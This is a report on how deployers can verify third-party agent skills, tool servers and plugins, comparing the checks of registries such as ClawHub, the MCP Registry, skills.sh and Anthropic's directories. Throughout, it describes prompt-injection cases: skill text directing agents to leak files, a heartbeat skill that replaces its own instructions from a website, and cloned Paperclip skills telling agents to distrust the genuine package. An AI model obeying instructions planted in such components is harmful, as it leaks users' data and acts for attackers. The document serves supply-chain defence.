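# Verifying the behavior of third-party agents, skills and tools from public registries

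## What deployers install, and what they would need to know about it

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by taking actions, such as reading files, running commands and calling outside services, and uses the results to choose its next step. People who run agents often extend them with parts that strangers wrote. They find these parts in registries, which are open catalogs where almost anyone can publish, similar to npm and PyPI, the public package catalogs for JavaScript and Python. A *component* is any such part, whether an agent, a skill, a plugin or a tool server. The *deployer* is the person or organization that runs the agent and is responsible for what it does. The *publisher* is the account, person or company that put the component in the registry.

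Before installing a component, a deployer typically has its name, the publisher's description and perhaps a download count. These don't establish what the component will do once an agent uses it, and the catalogs have grown too fast for anyone to read them through. Anthropic introduced skills in its coding agent Claude Code in October 2025. By January 2026, Liu, Chen and colleagues could collect 98,380 skills from two community registries for *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026). They confirmed that 157 were malicious, and the registries removed them all. The true number was probably higher, since the team ran only the 4,287 skills that had matched a warning pattern and classed the other 94,093 as likely benign.

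### How a skill reaches the model

A skill is a folder of written instructions for an agent. Agent Skills' *Specification*, which defines the open format, requires only one file, SKILL.md. This file opens with a name and a description, followed by instructions in ordinary prose. The folder can also include scripts, reference documents and templates.

Agent Skills' *Quickstart* builds a nearly minimal working skill, a folder named roll-dice that contains one file of under 20 lines. The file's description specifies that the skill is for requests to roll a die. Its body contains a one-line terminal command, which divides a random number by the number of sides and adds one to the remainder, and a note to fill in the number of sides.

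How that text gets into the model's context matters for security. The context is all the text the model works from when it produces its next output: the standing instructions, the user's messages and the results of earlier actions. When a session starts, the agent program scans its skill folders and copies only each skill's name and description into the context, which takes up roughly 100 tokens (word fragments) per skill. If the user then types "Roll a d20", the model matches the request to the description and opens SKILL.md, which adds the whole body to the context. The model then writes the command with 20 in the right place. The agent runs it, perhaps after asking permission, and the command returns a number.

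From then on, the stranger's instructions sit in the same context as the user's own words, and they tend to stay there. The Agent Skills guide for agent developers recommends exempting skill text from the trimming that removes old conversation, because an agent that loses its instructions midway performs worse without any visible error. It also recommends letting the model open other files in the skill's folder without asking the user each time. Both recommendations are sensible for usability, but they also mean that instructions loaded to roll a die once can remain in force long after the user has moved on.

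Anthropic's *Agent Skills* describes a larger skill for PDF files, with a form-filling guide and a script. The guide enters the context if the model opens it, but the script runs through the command line and only its output enters the context. The model therefore normally runs the script without having read it, so a deployer can't count on the model to detect problems in the code.

### Tool servers, plugins and agents

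A tool server is a program that offers an agent functions to call. Most use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic created. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the July 2026 specification, gives a weather service as an example. The agent's software requests a list of tools and receives an entry for `get_weather`, with a plain-language description and the input it expects, a city name or zip code. The model uses that description to decide when to call the tool. When it calls the tool with "New York", the server returns the temperature and sky conditions.

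The server can run on the deployer's machine or on the publisher's. If it runs on the publisher's, the deployer never holds the code. The specification also allows the list of tools to change over time. The software company Red Hat points out in its August 2026 guide to Claude Code plugins that an operator can change what a server returns without changing the plugin's repository, so the plugin's reviewers have no chance to object.

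A plugin is a package that bundles several components. According to Anthropic, a Claude Code plugin can contain skills, tool-server settings, agents and hooks. Hooks are commands that run automatically at fixed moments, such as after every edit, without a model deciding whether they should run. An enabled plugin is part of every session, even those in which the user never calls on it.

A published agent can be as small as one file inside such a plugin. The file defines a subagent, a helper with its own instructions that the main agent can delegate a task to. Other agents run as services on their publishers' computers, and connecting to one puts a deployer in much the same position as connecting to a remote tool server.

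### Whose permissions a component uses

The roll-dice skill needs only one harmless command, but on an ordinary laptop the agent that runs it may also be able to read the user's documents, saved passwords and cloud credentials. This is because operating systems give access rights to a user account and the programs running under it, and keep no record of which text file prompted a command. When the agent runs a line from SKILL.md, the operating system treats it like any other command from that user.

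Liu and colleagues describe skills as running with full user privileges. The same is true of tool servers on the user's own machine. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* asks developers to warn users that these servers run with the same privileges as the software that connects to them. Anthropic's plugin documentation says of plugins: "what the plugin runs, it runs as you". According to Red Hat, a skill can invoke a command that calls a script that contacts a tool server, even though the user agreed only to an install.

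What a component can access depends on where it runs. Anthropic's documentation describes different network access for the same skill folder in three environments. Through Anthropic's API, the skill runs in an isolated container with no network access. On the claude.ai website, network access depends on user and administrator settings. In Claude Code, the skill has the same network access as any other program on the computer. A remote tool server runs under its operator's account and can't open the deployer's files by itself, but it receives whatever the agent sends it, and its replies enter the model's context.

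Under the skill specification, a publisher can use the experimental "allowed-tools" field in SKILL.md to list tools that the user need not approve again. The list is easy to misread as a limit on what the skill may have the agent do, but nothing in the specification makes it one.

### Why written instructions can do as much harm as code

Conventional software keeps instructions and data apart, at least in principle, but a language model receives both as text. In a March post on tool descriptions, the Model Context Protocol maintainers (2026) wrote that models follow instructions they find in content and can't reliably tell a user's instructions from ones an attacker has planted. Planting such instructions is usually called prompt injection. An attacker who writes a skill hardly needs to sneak instructions in, because the user installs the skill for the agent to follow. If a line in SKILL.md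 directs the agent to send a private file somewhere and the model complies, the file is leaked just as it would be if a script had sent it.

Two studies found attackers using both malicious code and written instructions to the agent. *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills*, by Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues at the security company Snyk (2026), reports 76 confirmed malicious skills in ClawHub, the registry for the open-source agent OpenClaw. All 76 contained malicious code, and 91% combined it with prompt injection. In Liu and colleagues' 157 cases, by contrast, the skills that stole credentials through code tended not to be the ones that manipulated the agent through instructions. The two teams drew on different registries and used different categories, so this difference may not mean much.

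Harmful instructions in prose are less reliable than harmful code, because a script does the same thing on every run while an instruction works only if the model follows it. The dice tutorial warns that some models skip the command and answer on their own. But prose is harder to inspect. In Red Hat's example, three lines of a thorough 200-line skill leak data. Those lines look like all the others and contain no code for a conventional analyzer to parse. Red Hat's conclusion that skill text has no automated defense is fair for ordinary code-checking tools but too broad overall, because Snyk and Liu's team both used language models to search skill text for such instructions.

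### Three layers of risk

A reader can answer most questions about the roll-dice file in a minute, but the file is only one place where something can go wrong. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Erichsen and colleagues, May 2026), a paper from the OpenClaw Foundation and the chipmaker NVIDIA, separates three layers.

The *artifact layer* is the component's own files. The problems the paper assigns to this layer are hidden or conflicting instructions, dangerous scripts, exposed passwords and keys, untrusted download sources, and mismatches between stated purpose and actual behavior. In one clear mismatch that Liu and colleagues describe, a skill's publisher called it a calculator, but its script gave an outsider control of the user's machine.

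The *tool layer* is the set of tools, services and tool servers that the component expects the agent to use. Deployers need to know what authority they are delegating: which systems the component can reach, what data can flow through them, and whether the tools' descriptions are true. The dice skill looks less trivial at this layer, because the one tool it needs, the terminal, can do nearly anything the user can.

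The *runtime layer* is what the agent does when it follows the skill. A skill whose text looks harmless can still lead to harmful actions. Koc and colleagues hold that confirming behavior generally takes a sandbox, an isolated environment for running the component and recording its actions. ClawHub's three scanners examine a skill's files and, in one case, the tools and permissions it declares, but none of them fully captures what happens when the skill runs.

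Some of the risk also comes from the deployer's own setup. The MCP maintainers give the example of a tool called `search_emails`, which cannot be judged safe or dangerous without knowing what other tools the agent has. Data theft becomes possible when a session combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out, and each may come from a different publisher. Inspecting a single component cannot reveal that combination, and only the deployer knows what else is installed.

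### Hash, signature, provenance, attestation

A *hash* is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file's bytes. The widely used SHA-256 turns a file of any length into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same bytes always produce the same hash, while changing one character of SKILL.md produces a completely different one. SHA-256 is also designed to make it infeasible to construct another file with the same hash. A deployer who knows the hash of the dice skill that a reviewer read can therefore quickly check a downloaded copy against it. A match shows that the copies are identical, but their content could still be unsafe.

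A *signature* is a cryptographic mark showing that the holder of a particular key approved exactly these files. The signer combines the files' hash with a private key, and anyone who has the matching public key can check the result. Something else must connect the key to a person or company. Sigstore, an open-source signing system, does this with short-lived certificates tied to a login identity, and it records every signature in a public log. Publishers who use it have no permanent key for a thief to steal, but dishonest publishers can still sign their work.

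*Provenance* is a record of where a component came from and how it was built: the source repository, the exact revision, and the service that assembled the package. It matters because reviewers often read source code while deployers install a package that an automated process made from it. Red Hat distinguishes proof of who triggered a release from proof of what built it, and names Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) as a framework for the latter. Accurate provenance lets a deployer trace the package back to the source, but it doesn't show whether the source is malicious.

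An *attestation* is a statement about a component, signed so that others can verify who made it. It typically contains the component's hash, a claim and a signature. Attestations often record provenance, as when a build service attests that it made certain files from a certain revision. A *behavioral attestation* makes a claim about what the component does. A testing company might attest that it ran the dice skill on 200 requests in a sandbox and recorded no network connections. The signature proves that the company made the statement, but the statement's reliability depends on how the company tested the skill.

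### The questions a deployer has to answer

Someone deciding whether to install a component needs answers to five questions:

- Who published this?
- Is this the copy that was reviewed?
- What did inspection find?
- What does it do when run?
- Who vouches for its behavior, and on what evidence?

Confirming one fact about a skill does not settle the others that a deployer needs to know. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues examined a "heartbeat" skill that runs unsupervised every few hours and comes from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Suppose a deployer has confirmed that the skill comes from Moltbook and that its hash matches a copy that a careful reviewer read in full. Both checks are sound, but the skill's first instruction has the agent check Moltbook's website for a newer version and, if there is one, replace the skill's files with whatever the site supplies. After that update, the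 agent follows instructions that the reviewer never saw.

This matters even if Moltbook's operator intends no harm, because anyone who took over the website would gain the same channel into every agent running the skill. A deployer who recomputed the hash before each run would notice the replaced files. But this check would fail if the skill had the agent read fresh instructions from a web page and follow them without saving anything, because the skill's files would still match the reviewed copy.

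## What registries check before they list a component

Registries can answer some of these questions before a deployer sees a component, because every upload passes through them. They can require publishers to prove their identity, hold a release back while scanners run, or pay people to read it. Their checks vary widely. Some verify little beyond the publisher's control of a name, and at least two skill catalogs run no scanner.

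Failing some checks keeps a component out of the catalog, while failing others only adds a warning to its page, which the deployer has to notice and act on. Registries tend to describe both kinds of check in similar terms, so a deployer has to read their documentation closely to tell which is which.

### The official MCP Registry

The Model Context Protocol (2025) project announced a preview of its official catalog of tool servers in September 2025. Each entry is a short file that gives a server's name, description and location, but the catalog holds no code. The location can be a package on npm, PyPI or Docker Hub, or the web address of a remote server. In the project's example, the entry "weather v1.2.0" points to a package called weather-mcp on npm.

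The main check is whether a publisher controls the name it wants to use. Server names follow a reversed web address, as in `com.example/server` or `io.github.username/server`, and the publisher must prove control of that domain or GitHub account. It can do this through GitHub, the domain's DNS records, or an HTTP challenge that only someone who controls the website can pass. A publisher who fails can't list anything under that name. Glama's *Official MCP Registry Server.json Requirements* (2026) reproduces the publishing rules, which also include a check on who owns the package that an entry points to. Singh points out in *The State of MCP Registries* that lookalike names remain possible, because the owner of a misleading domain can prove control of it too.

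The registry leaves code scanning to the package registries that host the code and to aggregators, downstream catalogs that copy its entries and may add their own checks. Before the first version came out, Antanavicius, one of the people building the registry, told the security company Socket that the team was leaving source-code scanning and defenses against malicious tool descriptions for later versions. According to its documentation, the registry is still a preview and still delegates scanning.

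This arrangement works less well for remote servers, because when an entry points to a web address, there is no package for npm or PyPI to scan. Unless an aggregator tests the running server, it may reach deployers with at most its metadata inspected.

The Model Context Protocol moderation policy is light by design. Under the policy, the maintainers remove illegal content, malware, spam and servers that don't work. They leave up servers with bugs or known security vulnerabilities because they want downstream catalogs to make those decisions. The policy makes no guarantees and advises consumers to "assume minimal-to-no moderation".

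Deployers may still find a server after the official registry's maintainers remove it. The maintainers mark the server as deleted, but its metadata normally stays available to other catalogs, which may or may not drop it. The project expects those catalogs to fetch new data perhaps once an hour, and it intends agent software to read from them rather than from the official registry. A deployer who finds a tool server through a downstream marketplace therefore also needs to know that marketplace's rules, since the official registry's checks mostly cover the server's name.

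### ClawHub since February 2026

ClawHub checked very little at first. In early 2026, a publisher needed only a one-week-old GitHub account, according to the identity company Auth0. Auth0 also describes a single attacker uploading 354 malicious packages in what looked like an automated run. Koc and colleagues report that an audit by the security firm Koi found 341 malicious skills among 2,857, and that Koi later raised its count to 824 as the marketplace grew.

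OpenClaw's first announced partner was VirusTotal, a service that checks files against about seventy antivirus engines. OneClickClaw's *Managed AI Hosting Just Got a Security Upgrade* (2026) dates the announcement to February 7, 2026, and describes an additional code analysis that uses Google's Gemini model. OpenClaw used the results to flag skills that contained known malware and to ban their publishers automatically.

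Antivirus engines were built for a narrower problem than vetting skills, which can be harmful without being malware in the usual sense. OpenClaw gives the example of a skill that claims to summarize a user's logs but carries a script that sends them elsewhere. Another skill might be written in good faith but direct the agent to a command that wipes a production system if the agent picks the wrong option.

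OpenClaw's next major change was a collaboration with NVIDIA, announced in a post that the reference list of *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) dates to June 1, 2026. Under the new process, three scanners examined each new skill version:

- VirusTotal looked for known malware.
- ClawHub's static analysis looked for dangerous patterns in code and text.
- NVIDIA's SkillSpector looked for risks specific to agents, such as hidden instructions or a mismatch between a skill's stated purpose and its behavior.

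An AI reviewer called ClawScan then read all three reports, along with the skill's provenance, metadata and moderation history, and gave a verdict of clean, suspicious or malicious.

A suspicious verdict from ClawScan didn't remove a skill from public view on ClawHub. In Koc and colleagues' May 31 snapshot of 67,453 public skill versions, ClawScan had rated 25,504 (about 38%) suspicious and 206 malicious. Nearly all the verdicts came from OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and the team describes them as the registry's automated decisions, not established facts. SkillSpector's findings were advisory, and OpenClaw mentions one skill with 173 of them that ClawScan still rated suspicious rather than malicious.

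#### The current process

ClawHub's current rules are stricter about what it publishes. According to OpenClaw's *Publishing*, ClawHub first checks that the uploader's access token, a secret that identifies an account, can publish for the chosen owner. It then validates the name, version, metadata and files, and stores the release as pending. Users can't find the release in search, install it or download it while automated security checks run on those exact files. If the checks find malicious content, ClawHub doesn't publish the release.

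ClawHub also withholds a release if the checks fail repeatedly or run out of time. If a registry published whatever its scanners couldn't finish checking, attackers would have a reason to build skills that crash the scanners.

A warning short of "malicious" doesn't block a listing. OpenClaw's *Security Audits* defines four results for a completed audit. "Pass" means the audit found no visible issue above low risk. "Review" asks the user to read the findings first, "Warn" asks for extra caution over a high-impact concern, and "Malicious" means the user should not install the release. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, November 2026) reported on 85,130 skills collected from ClawHub. The scanner SkillSpector recommended against installing 45.8% of those it analyzed. All of these skills were in the catalog, whether or not the scanner was right about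 them.

The audit page now combines SkillSpector, ClawScan's own risk analysis and, for skills, Tencent's A.I.G. scanner. A.I.G., which was added between June and November, supplies evidence to ClawScan and can't block a release by itself. Its current version can't inspect compiled Python files, so ClawHub rejects any skill that contains them until Tencent ships a fix.

OpenClaw no longer lists VirusTotal as part of the audit, and doesn't explain there whether it still runs in the background. Yang and colleagues also omit it from their list of ClawHub's detectors, which consists of SkillSpector, Tencent's scanner and ClawHub's own rule-based engine. If ClawHub has dropped VirusTotal, it may have lost some ability to detect malicious skills, since VirusTotal flagged 150 of the 206 skills rated malicious in the May snapshot.

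ClawScan mainly checks whether a component's name, summary, requested permissions and content fit together. A skill that needs a password can pass if its publisher discloses this and the skill's purpose explains it. The evidence includes context from the publisher. OpenClaw's *CLI*, in a copy from May, describes a note that publishers could attach to explain behavior that might otherwise look unusual. This probably prevents many false alarms about honest publishers, but it also lets publishers address the reviewer of their own components.

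The documentation doesn't mention routine human review before publication or a test run of the component. OpenClaw calls its audits strong safety signals but says they don't guarantee that a release is free of risk.

ClawHub doesn't appear to sign skills either. In May, Koc and colleagues listed signing as a proposed final step in the process, not yet implemented, and the current publishing and audit documentation still doesn't mention it. For plugins, the May command reference describes a hash check on downloads but no signature from the publisher or ClawHub.

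#### After a component is listed

Most human involvement seems to come after a component is listed. Signed-in users can report malicious listings, impersonation and undeclared permissions, and moderators can hide a listing or hold a publisher's future releases. OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety* also describes daily checks for signs of publisher abuse. A publisher who crosses a threshold can receive an automatic warning with a deadline, then an automatic penalty if the next eligible scan after that deadline gives the same result. A separate tool, Plugin Inspector, runs on plugins after release and again each night, but it never blocks publication.

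According to the May command reference, a user report didn't by itself hide a package or stop downloads, so a deployer could still install something others had already reported. ClawHub also doesn't handle ordinary vulnerabilities in other people's code. OpenClaw's *Security* directs anyone who finds one to the component's publisher or source repository.

### What a skill card contains

The June collaboration also introduced skill cards, short documents that describe a skill to the people deciding whether to use it. NVIDIA's *Write Skill Cards People Can Trust* gives a template with ten entries:

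- a one-sentence description
- the person or team accountable for the skill
- the license or terms of use
- the intended users and purpose
- the countries or regions where the skill is meant for use
- known risks and how to reduce them
- references, including scan reports
- the type and format of the output
- the version, release tag or signing identifier
- ethical considerations

The guidance on risks is the most useful part. NVIDIA considers "The skill uses APIs" too weak and prefers the card to state which data goes to which service and what must never be sent. For the dice skill, a card could state that the skill runs one terminal command, returns a number and needs no network access. A deployer could check each claim against the file. NVIDIA considers a card finished when a reviewer who hasn't looked at the code can tell from it what the skill is for, who is responsible for it, what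 it produces, what could go wrong and what evidence supports the release.

NVIDIA and ClawHub use the same name for two rather different documents. NVIDIA expects the skill's authors to complete the card, using another skill that guides them through the sections. ClawHub produces its own cards, which cover who published a skill, where it came from, what it can do and what ClawScan found. According to OpenClaw, ClawHub verifies all of this rather than relying on the publisher's description, which is an advantage when the publisher is a stranger. But ClawScan's findings are no more reliable on the card than the automated review that produced them.

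### skills.sh and other skill catalogs

skills.sh is a public skill catalog that relies on three outside companies. Yang and colleagues identify the scanners as Gen Agent Trust Hub, Snyk Agent Scan and Socket. All three run as remote services with closed source code, so the team couldn't examine how they reach their decisions and excluded them from its tests.

Deployers can see the audit results for each skill. The skills.sh audit page *glean-plugin-checklist* (2026), for example, shows that Snyk passed the skill, rated it low risk and found no issues. Snyk analyzed the skill as it stood on February 23, 2026. It is unclear whether skills.sh repeats these audits whenever a publisher changes a skill, or whether a bad result keeps a skill out of the catalog.

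Another catalog, SkillMD, uses SkillSpector along with a Cisco scanner and a simple tool of its own. Its own tool reports four flags for a skill's capabilities and has no rule for blocking anything.

Yang and colleagues list no scanner for two other catalogs, SkillsMP and skills.rest. SkillsMP indexes more than four million skill files, nearly fifty times the number of skills the team collected from ClawHub. The same skill can appear in several catalogs, so a deployer who finds one on SkillsMP may be able to look up an audit elsewhere, but the audit only helps if the files are the same.

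### NVIDIA's verified skills

NVIDIA's catalog has the most demanding documented requirements. NVIDIA calls a skill verified when the company has cataloged, scanned, evaluated, signed and documented it. Checking is also easiest for NVIDIA, because the catalog covers skills for its own products that come from the teams responsible for them, so there are no anonymous publishers to identify.

The scan runs before publication and checks for ordinary software risks, hidden instructions, excessive permissions and mismatches between a skill's purpose and its behavior. In the evaluation, an agent attempts the same tasks with and without the skill, and NVIDIA publishes the measured difference. NVIDIA also supplies a skill card and a separate signature file for each skill.

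NVIDIA doesn't say what score a skill needs or which scan findings would stop its release. It expects a security review before publication but doesn't document how much of that review people carry out. "Verified" refers to what happened before release. NVIDIA presents verification as a way to control which skills enter a workflow, and leaves what the agent does with them to separate runtime controls.

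NVIDIA distributes these skills through skills.sh as well as its own site. Two skills on skills.sh can therefore have gone through very different processes, so a deployer needs to check the publisher's process as well as the catalog's.

### Anthropic's directories

Anthropic involves people more than most registries do, at least for plugins. To submit one, a developer on a paid Claude plan connects a GitHub account and names the repository that holds the plugin. Anthropic checks with GitHub that the account can push changes to that repository, which shows that the developer controls the code but not who they are. The developer must also answer questions about data handling, such as whether the plugin stores personal data or sends it to other services.

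Anthropic then validates the plugin's structure and runs a security scan. If the version fails, Anthropic doesn't publish it, and the developer may see a reason such as "Sends data to an undisclosed destination". Some findings hold a version until an Anthropic reviewer has read and cleared it. Once a version passes, by default the developer requests publication and a reviewer publishes it. Anthropic doesn't describe how closely the reviewer examines it at that stage.

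Anthropic applies one of several settings to each plugin, some of which let later versions go live without a reviewer if they pass the security scan. If a new version fails the scan, the directory keeps offering the last published one, and no later version is published until a reviewer clears the plugin. Anthropic accepts skills and tool servers that run on the user's own computer only as part of a plugin.

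Anthropic's directory policy is unusually specific about written instructions. It prohibits hidden or encoded instructions, attempts to bypass Claude's safeguards, and components that direct Claude to fetch behavioral instructions from external sources. The last rule appears to cover Moltbook's heartbeat skill, which replaces its own files from a website. Such a policy addresses a problem that hash checks can miss, but enforcing it depends on a person or an automated check noticing the violation.

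Remote tool servers, which Anthropic calls connectors, go through a lighter process. Anthropic scans each one automatically for policy compliance and by default lists it with a "Community" label. It later selects some that seem highly useful to Claude users for a "Verified" review, in which reviewers run a functional test of every tool. These connectors get the closest testing, but they may not be the riskiest.

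The label also doesn't change how a connector's tools run. Developers must mark each tool as read-only or destructive, and Claude can use read-only tools without asking for confirmation each time. If a developer wrongly marks a destructive tool as read-only, Claude could run it without a confirmation the user would have wanted. Anthropic requires accurate descriptions, but the only check it documents for a Community connector is the automated scan.

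Anthropic promises initial and ongoing reviews in its policy, but its directory terms state that it "is not obligated to monitor" listed software and may test or remove it at any time. In the repository for its official Claude Code plugins, Anthropic warns that it "cannot verify that they will work as intended or that they won't change", according to a May 2026 copy in agskills.dev's *access*.

#### Scanning for skills that never enter the directory

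Companies can also upload and share skills internally, without using Anthropic's public directory. Anthropic has offered a scan for these skills since August 2026, but only on Enterprise plans, which start at 20 seats. Novaknown's *Anthropic Sold Small Teams Claude Add-ons and Kept the Malware Check* (2026) criticizes this restriction. Anthropic scans every plugin version in its public directory, so the article overstates the problem when it says that only Enterprise customers get malware checks. The criticism holds for skills from other sources, because smaller companies have to read those files themselves.

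Where the scan is available, Anthropic installs a skill normally if it passes. If Claude can't fully verify the skill, the user sees a caution banner and can continue after acknowledging it. Novaknown reports that Claude add-ons have no signatures, while Microsoft's VS Code marketplace signs every extension and scans it for malware.

### OpenAI, GitHub and Docker

Before OpenAI lists a plugin, the publisher needs a verified developer or business identity, and every skill in the plugin must pass safety and security scans, which can take up to two hours. If the plugin connects to a tool server, the server's tools must also pass a scan. The publisher must prove control of the server's domain and justify how each tool is labeled, including whether it only reads data or can destroy it.

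These publishers also submit a demo recording and exactly eight test cases, five positive and three negative. If the server requires a login, they must supply credentials for a reviewer. This requirement suggests that somebody tries the plugin, but it is unclear whether a person runs all eight tests. Because the publisher writes the tests, they are better suited to showing that a plugin works than to finding behavior it was designed to hide.

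GitHub verifies the publishers of Marketplace apps by confirming that it has a way to contact the organization and that the organization has turned on two-factor authentication and verified its domain. Verification lets a publisher sell paid plans. A verified badge is therefore good evidence of who publishes an app but very little evidence of what the app does. GitHub has separate rules for Actions, the automation components in the same Marketplace.

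Docker has concentrated on updates to its MCP Catalog. It ties every server it builds to a specific commit, a recorded state of the source code, so that deployers can trace each release to its code. An automated process keeps submitted servers up to date, and AI agents review the incoming changes. This review is one of the few processes aimed directly at components that were harmless when they entered a catalog and changed afterwards. It is unclear what Docker does when the review finds a problem. Docker also labels publishers so that users can tell official, verified servers from community contributions.

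### The registries compared

"Undocumented" means that a registry's listing rules don't mention the check, though the registry may still run it. "Unclear" means that the sources don't settle the point. All entries are current as of the start of December 2026.

| Registry | Publisher identity | File scan | Human review | Test run | Signature | Checks after listing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official MCP Registry | Control of a GitHub account or domain | None; left to package registries and aggregators | Undocumented before listing | Undocumented | Undocumented | Manual removal of malware, spam, illegal content and broken servers |
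| ClawHub | Account must have access to the chosen owner name | Yes; only a malicious result or an unfinished check blocks listing | Undocumented before listing; moderators handle reports and holds | Undocumented | Undocumented; proposed in May 2026 | User reports, daily abuse checks on publishers, nightly plugin inspection |
| skills.sh | Unclear | Three outside scanners; effect on listing unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
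| NVIDIA verified skills | NVIDIA's own product teams | Yes, before publication; blocking rule undocumented | Security review expected; human share undocumented | Yes, with and without the skill | Yes | Undocumented |
| Anthropic plugins | Push access to the GitHub repository | Yes, every version; failure blocks it | A reviewer publishes each version by default; some updates skip this | Undocumented as a routine step | None, according to Novaknown | Scan of each new version; ongoing reviews |
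| Anthropic connectors | Server domain should match the service | Automated policy scan of the server | Only for the Verified label | Every tool, only for the Verified label | Undocumented | Ongoing reviews |
| OpenAI plugins | Verified developer or business; domain check for tool servers | Yes; every bundled skill must pass | Unclear | Publisher supplies eight test cases for tool servers; who runs them is unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
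| GitHub Marketplace apps | Contact, two-factor authentication and domain, for verified publishers | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Docker MCP Catalog | Labels separate official from community publishers | AI review of incoming changes; blocking rule unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | AI review of updates |

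## Confirming who published a component

Most registries that check a publisher's identity confirm that the publisher controls an account or a domain. Deployers usually want to know more than that, such as whether a skill named after a product comes from the product's maker. Attackers on npm and PyPI have exploited this difference for about a decade, and by early 2026 they were doing the same on ClawHub.

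### Typosquatting

Typosquatting means publishing a package under a name that people are likely to mistake for a well-known one. Someone who wants the npm package `cross-env` but types `crossenv` gets whatever the owner of `crossenv` has uploaded, because the installer fetches the package with the exact name typed.

In *Typosquatting in Programming Language Package Managers*, a bachelor's thesis at the University of Hamburg, Tschacher (2016) measured how often people mistakenly install packages with confusing names. Tschacher uploaded more than 200 packages with misspelled or otherwise confusing names to PyPI, npm and RubyGems, the catalog for the Ruby language. The packages did little except report that they had run. Over several months, they sent reports from 17,289 distinct internet addresses, and at least 43.6% of those machines had run the package with administrator rights.

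In July 2017 an attacker used the method on npm, uploading crossenv and more than thirty other lookalike packages that sent users' stored passwords and keys to an outside server. npm counted about 700 downloads of crossenv. In its incident report, npm attributed most of these to mirrors, which automatically copy every version of every package, and estimated at most 50 real installations.

Typosquatting was also the most common method in the first large collection of such attacks, *Backstabber's Knife Collection* (Ohm, Plate and colleagues, 2020). Of its 174 malicious packages from npm, PyPI and RubyGems, 61% used typosquatting. The collection includes only packages that were caught, and a misspelled name is fairly easy to catch, so the true share may be lower.

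### Dependency confusion and invented names

An attacker can also register a correct name that nobody has claimed in the public catalog. Many companies keep internal packages in a private registry, but some installers also check the public catalog and install whichever package has the higher version number. An outsider can then get code onto the company's machines by publishing a package with the same name and a higher version number, which is called dependency confusion. Birsan tested this with permission and got code to run inside more than 35 organizations, including Apple, Microsoft and PayPal (*Dependency Confusion*, 2021).

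Companies that use tool servers can have a similar arrangement. Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry* advises those with private servers to host a private registry, so internal and public names are in separate catalogs. The official registry's naming rule gives some protection because it prevents outsiders from registering names under a company's domain, but it doesn't protect the npm or PyPI packages that the company's servers depend on.

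Language models have created another supply of unclaimed names by sometimes recommending packages that don't exist. Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025), in *We Have a Package for You!*, had 16 models write 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. About a fifth of the packages the models recommended did not exist, and these had 205,474 distinct names. The average rate was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. The tested models are now old, and current ones probably invent fewer names.

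When the team ran the same prompts ten more times, 43% of the invented names came back every time. This repetition is more worrying than the overall rate because an attacker can ask a model for code, note the names it makes up and register them before the model suggests them to other users. Lanyado (2024), a researcher at the security company Lasso, registered one such name, huggingface-cli, as an empty package and counted more than 30,000 downloads in three months.

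Agents now do much of the installing, so a person may not get the chance to notice an unfamiliar name first. *How AI coding tools could amplify software supply-chain attacks* (Adebayo, 2026) reports measurements by Bloom Security, which sells protection to large companies. Agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical company computer, and the number can approach 350 on developers' machines. These counts exclude the additional packages that each one brings in.

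### Stolen publisher accounts

Reading the name carefully can, in principle, defeat the methods above, but it doesn't help when an attacker takes over the genuine publisher's account, because the name and the account are then both correct.

The best-known case is Shai-Hulud, a worm that spread through npm in September 2025. When it ran on a package maintainer's machine, it searched for npm access tokens and used them to release infected versions of that maintainer's other packages. Each infected release could spread the worm to more maintainers. GitHub, which owns npm, removed more than 500 compromised packages. A second wave in November 2025 infected several hundred more.

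A deployer who correctly confirmed the publisher of any of these packages would still have received the worm. GitHub responded with plans to make access tokens expire sooner, require stronger logins for publishing, and move publishers to a system that doesn't store tokens.

### ClawHavoc

Agent registries inherited several of these problems. Koi's *ClawHavoc* (2026), the first full audit of ClawHub, found 341 malicious skills among 2,857. Koi attributes 335 of them to a single campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. Nearly all of these had professional-looking documentation that told the user to install another program first, which was malware.

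Only a small part of the campaign was typosquatting in the strict sense. Koi counts 29 skills, about 9% of the 335, with names like clawhubb and cllawhub that imitated ClawHub's own command-line tool. Many others spelled a familiar brand correctly, including 17 that claimed to work with Google Workspace and 28 for Phantom, a cryptocurrency wallet. Checking for misspellings would not have caught these. A brand in a skill's name is also not suspicious in itself, because honest developers write skills for other companies' products and name the skills after them.

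By February 16, 2026, ClawHub had grown to more than 10,700 skills, and Koi had found 824 malicious ones. That figure is the total for all of Koi's findings, though some later reports give it as the size of ClawHavoc. As the registry grew, the malicious share fell from about 12% to about 8%, although the number of malicious skills more than doubled.

The method stayed in use after the skills were removed. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found two skills built on the same pattern that one account had published on May 17, 2026. They used a different server and different malware, so they may have come from imitators. Banning a publisher does little to stop an attacker who can easily open a new account, and a deployer can learn almost nothing from an account with no history.

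### The cloned Paperclip skills

The developers of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, use the GitHub name paperclipai. On July 2, 2026, an attacker created a GitHub organization called getpaperclipai, registered a similar web domain, and copied Paperclip's entire source code, including its skills. *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain*, by Zenity, a company that secures AI agents, reconstructs what happened next.

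The copied skills were on skills.sh by July 5, still identical to the originals. On July 11 the attacker added malicious instructions, describing the attacker's copy as the only supported way to install Paperclip and warning agents against the genuine npm package. The skills reached eighth place on the site's trending list that day. An agent that relied on the skill to identify the real software would have mistaken the attacker's copy for it. Vercel, which runs skills.sh, and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, removed everything within 12 hours of hearing from Zenity at the start of August.

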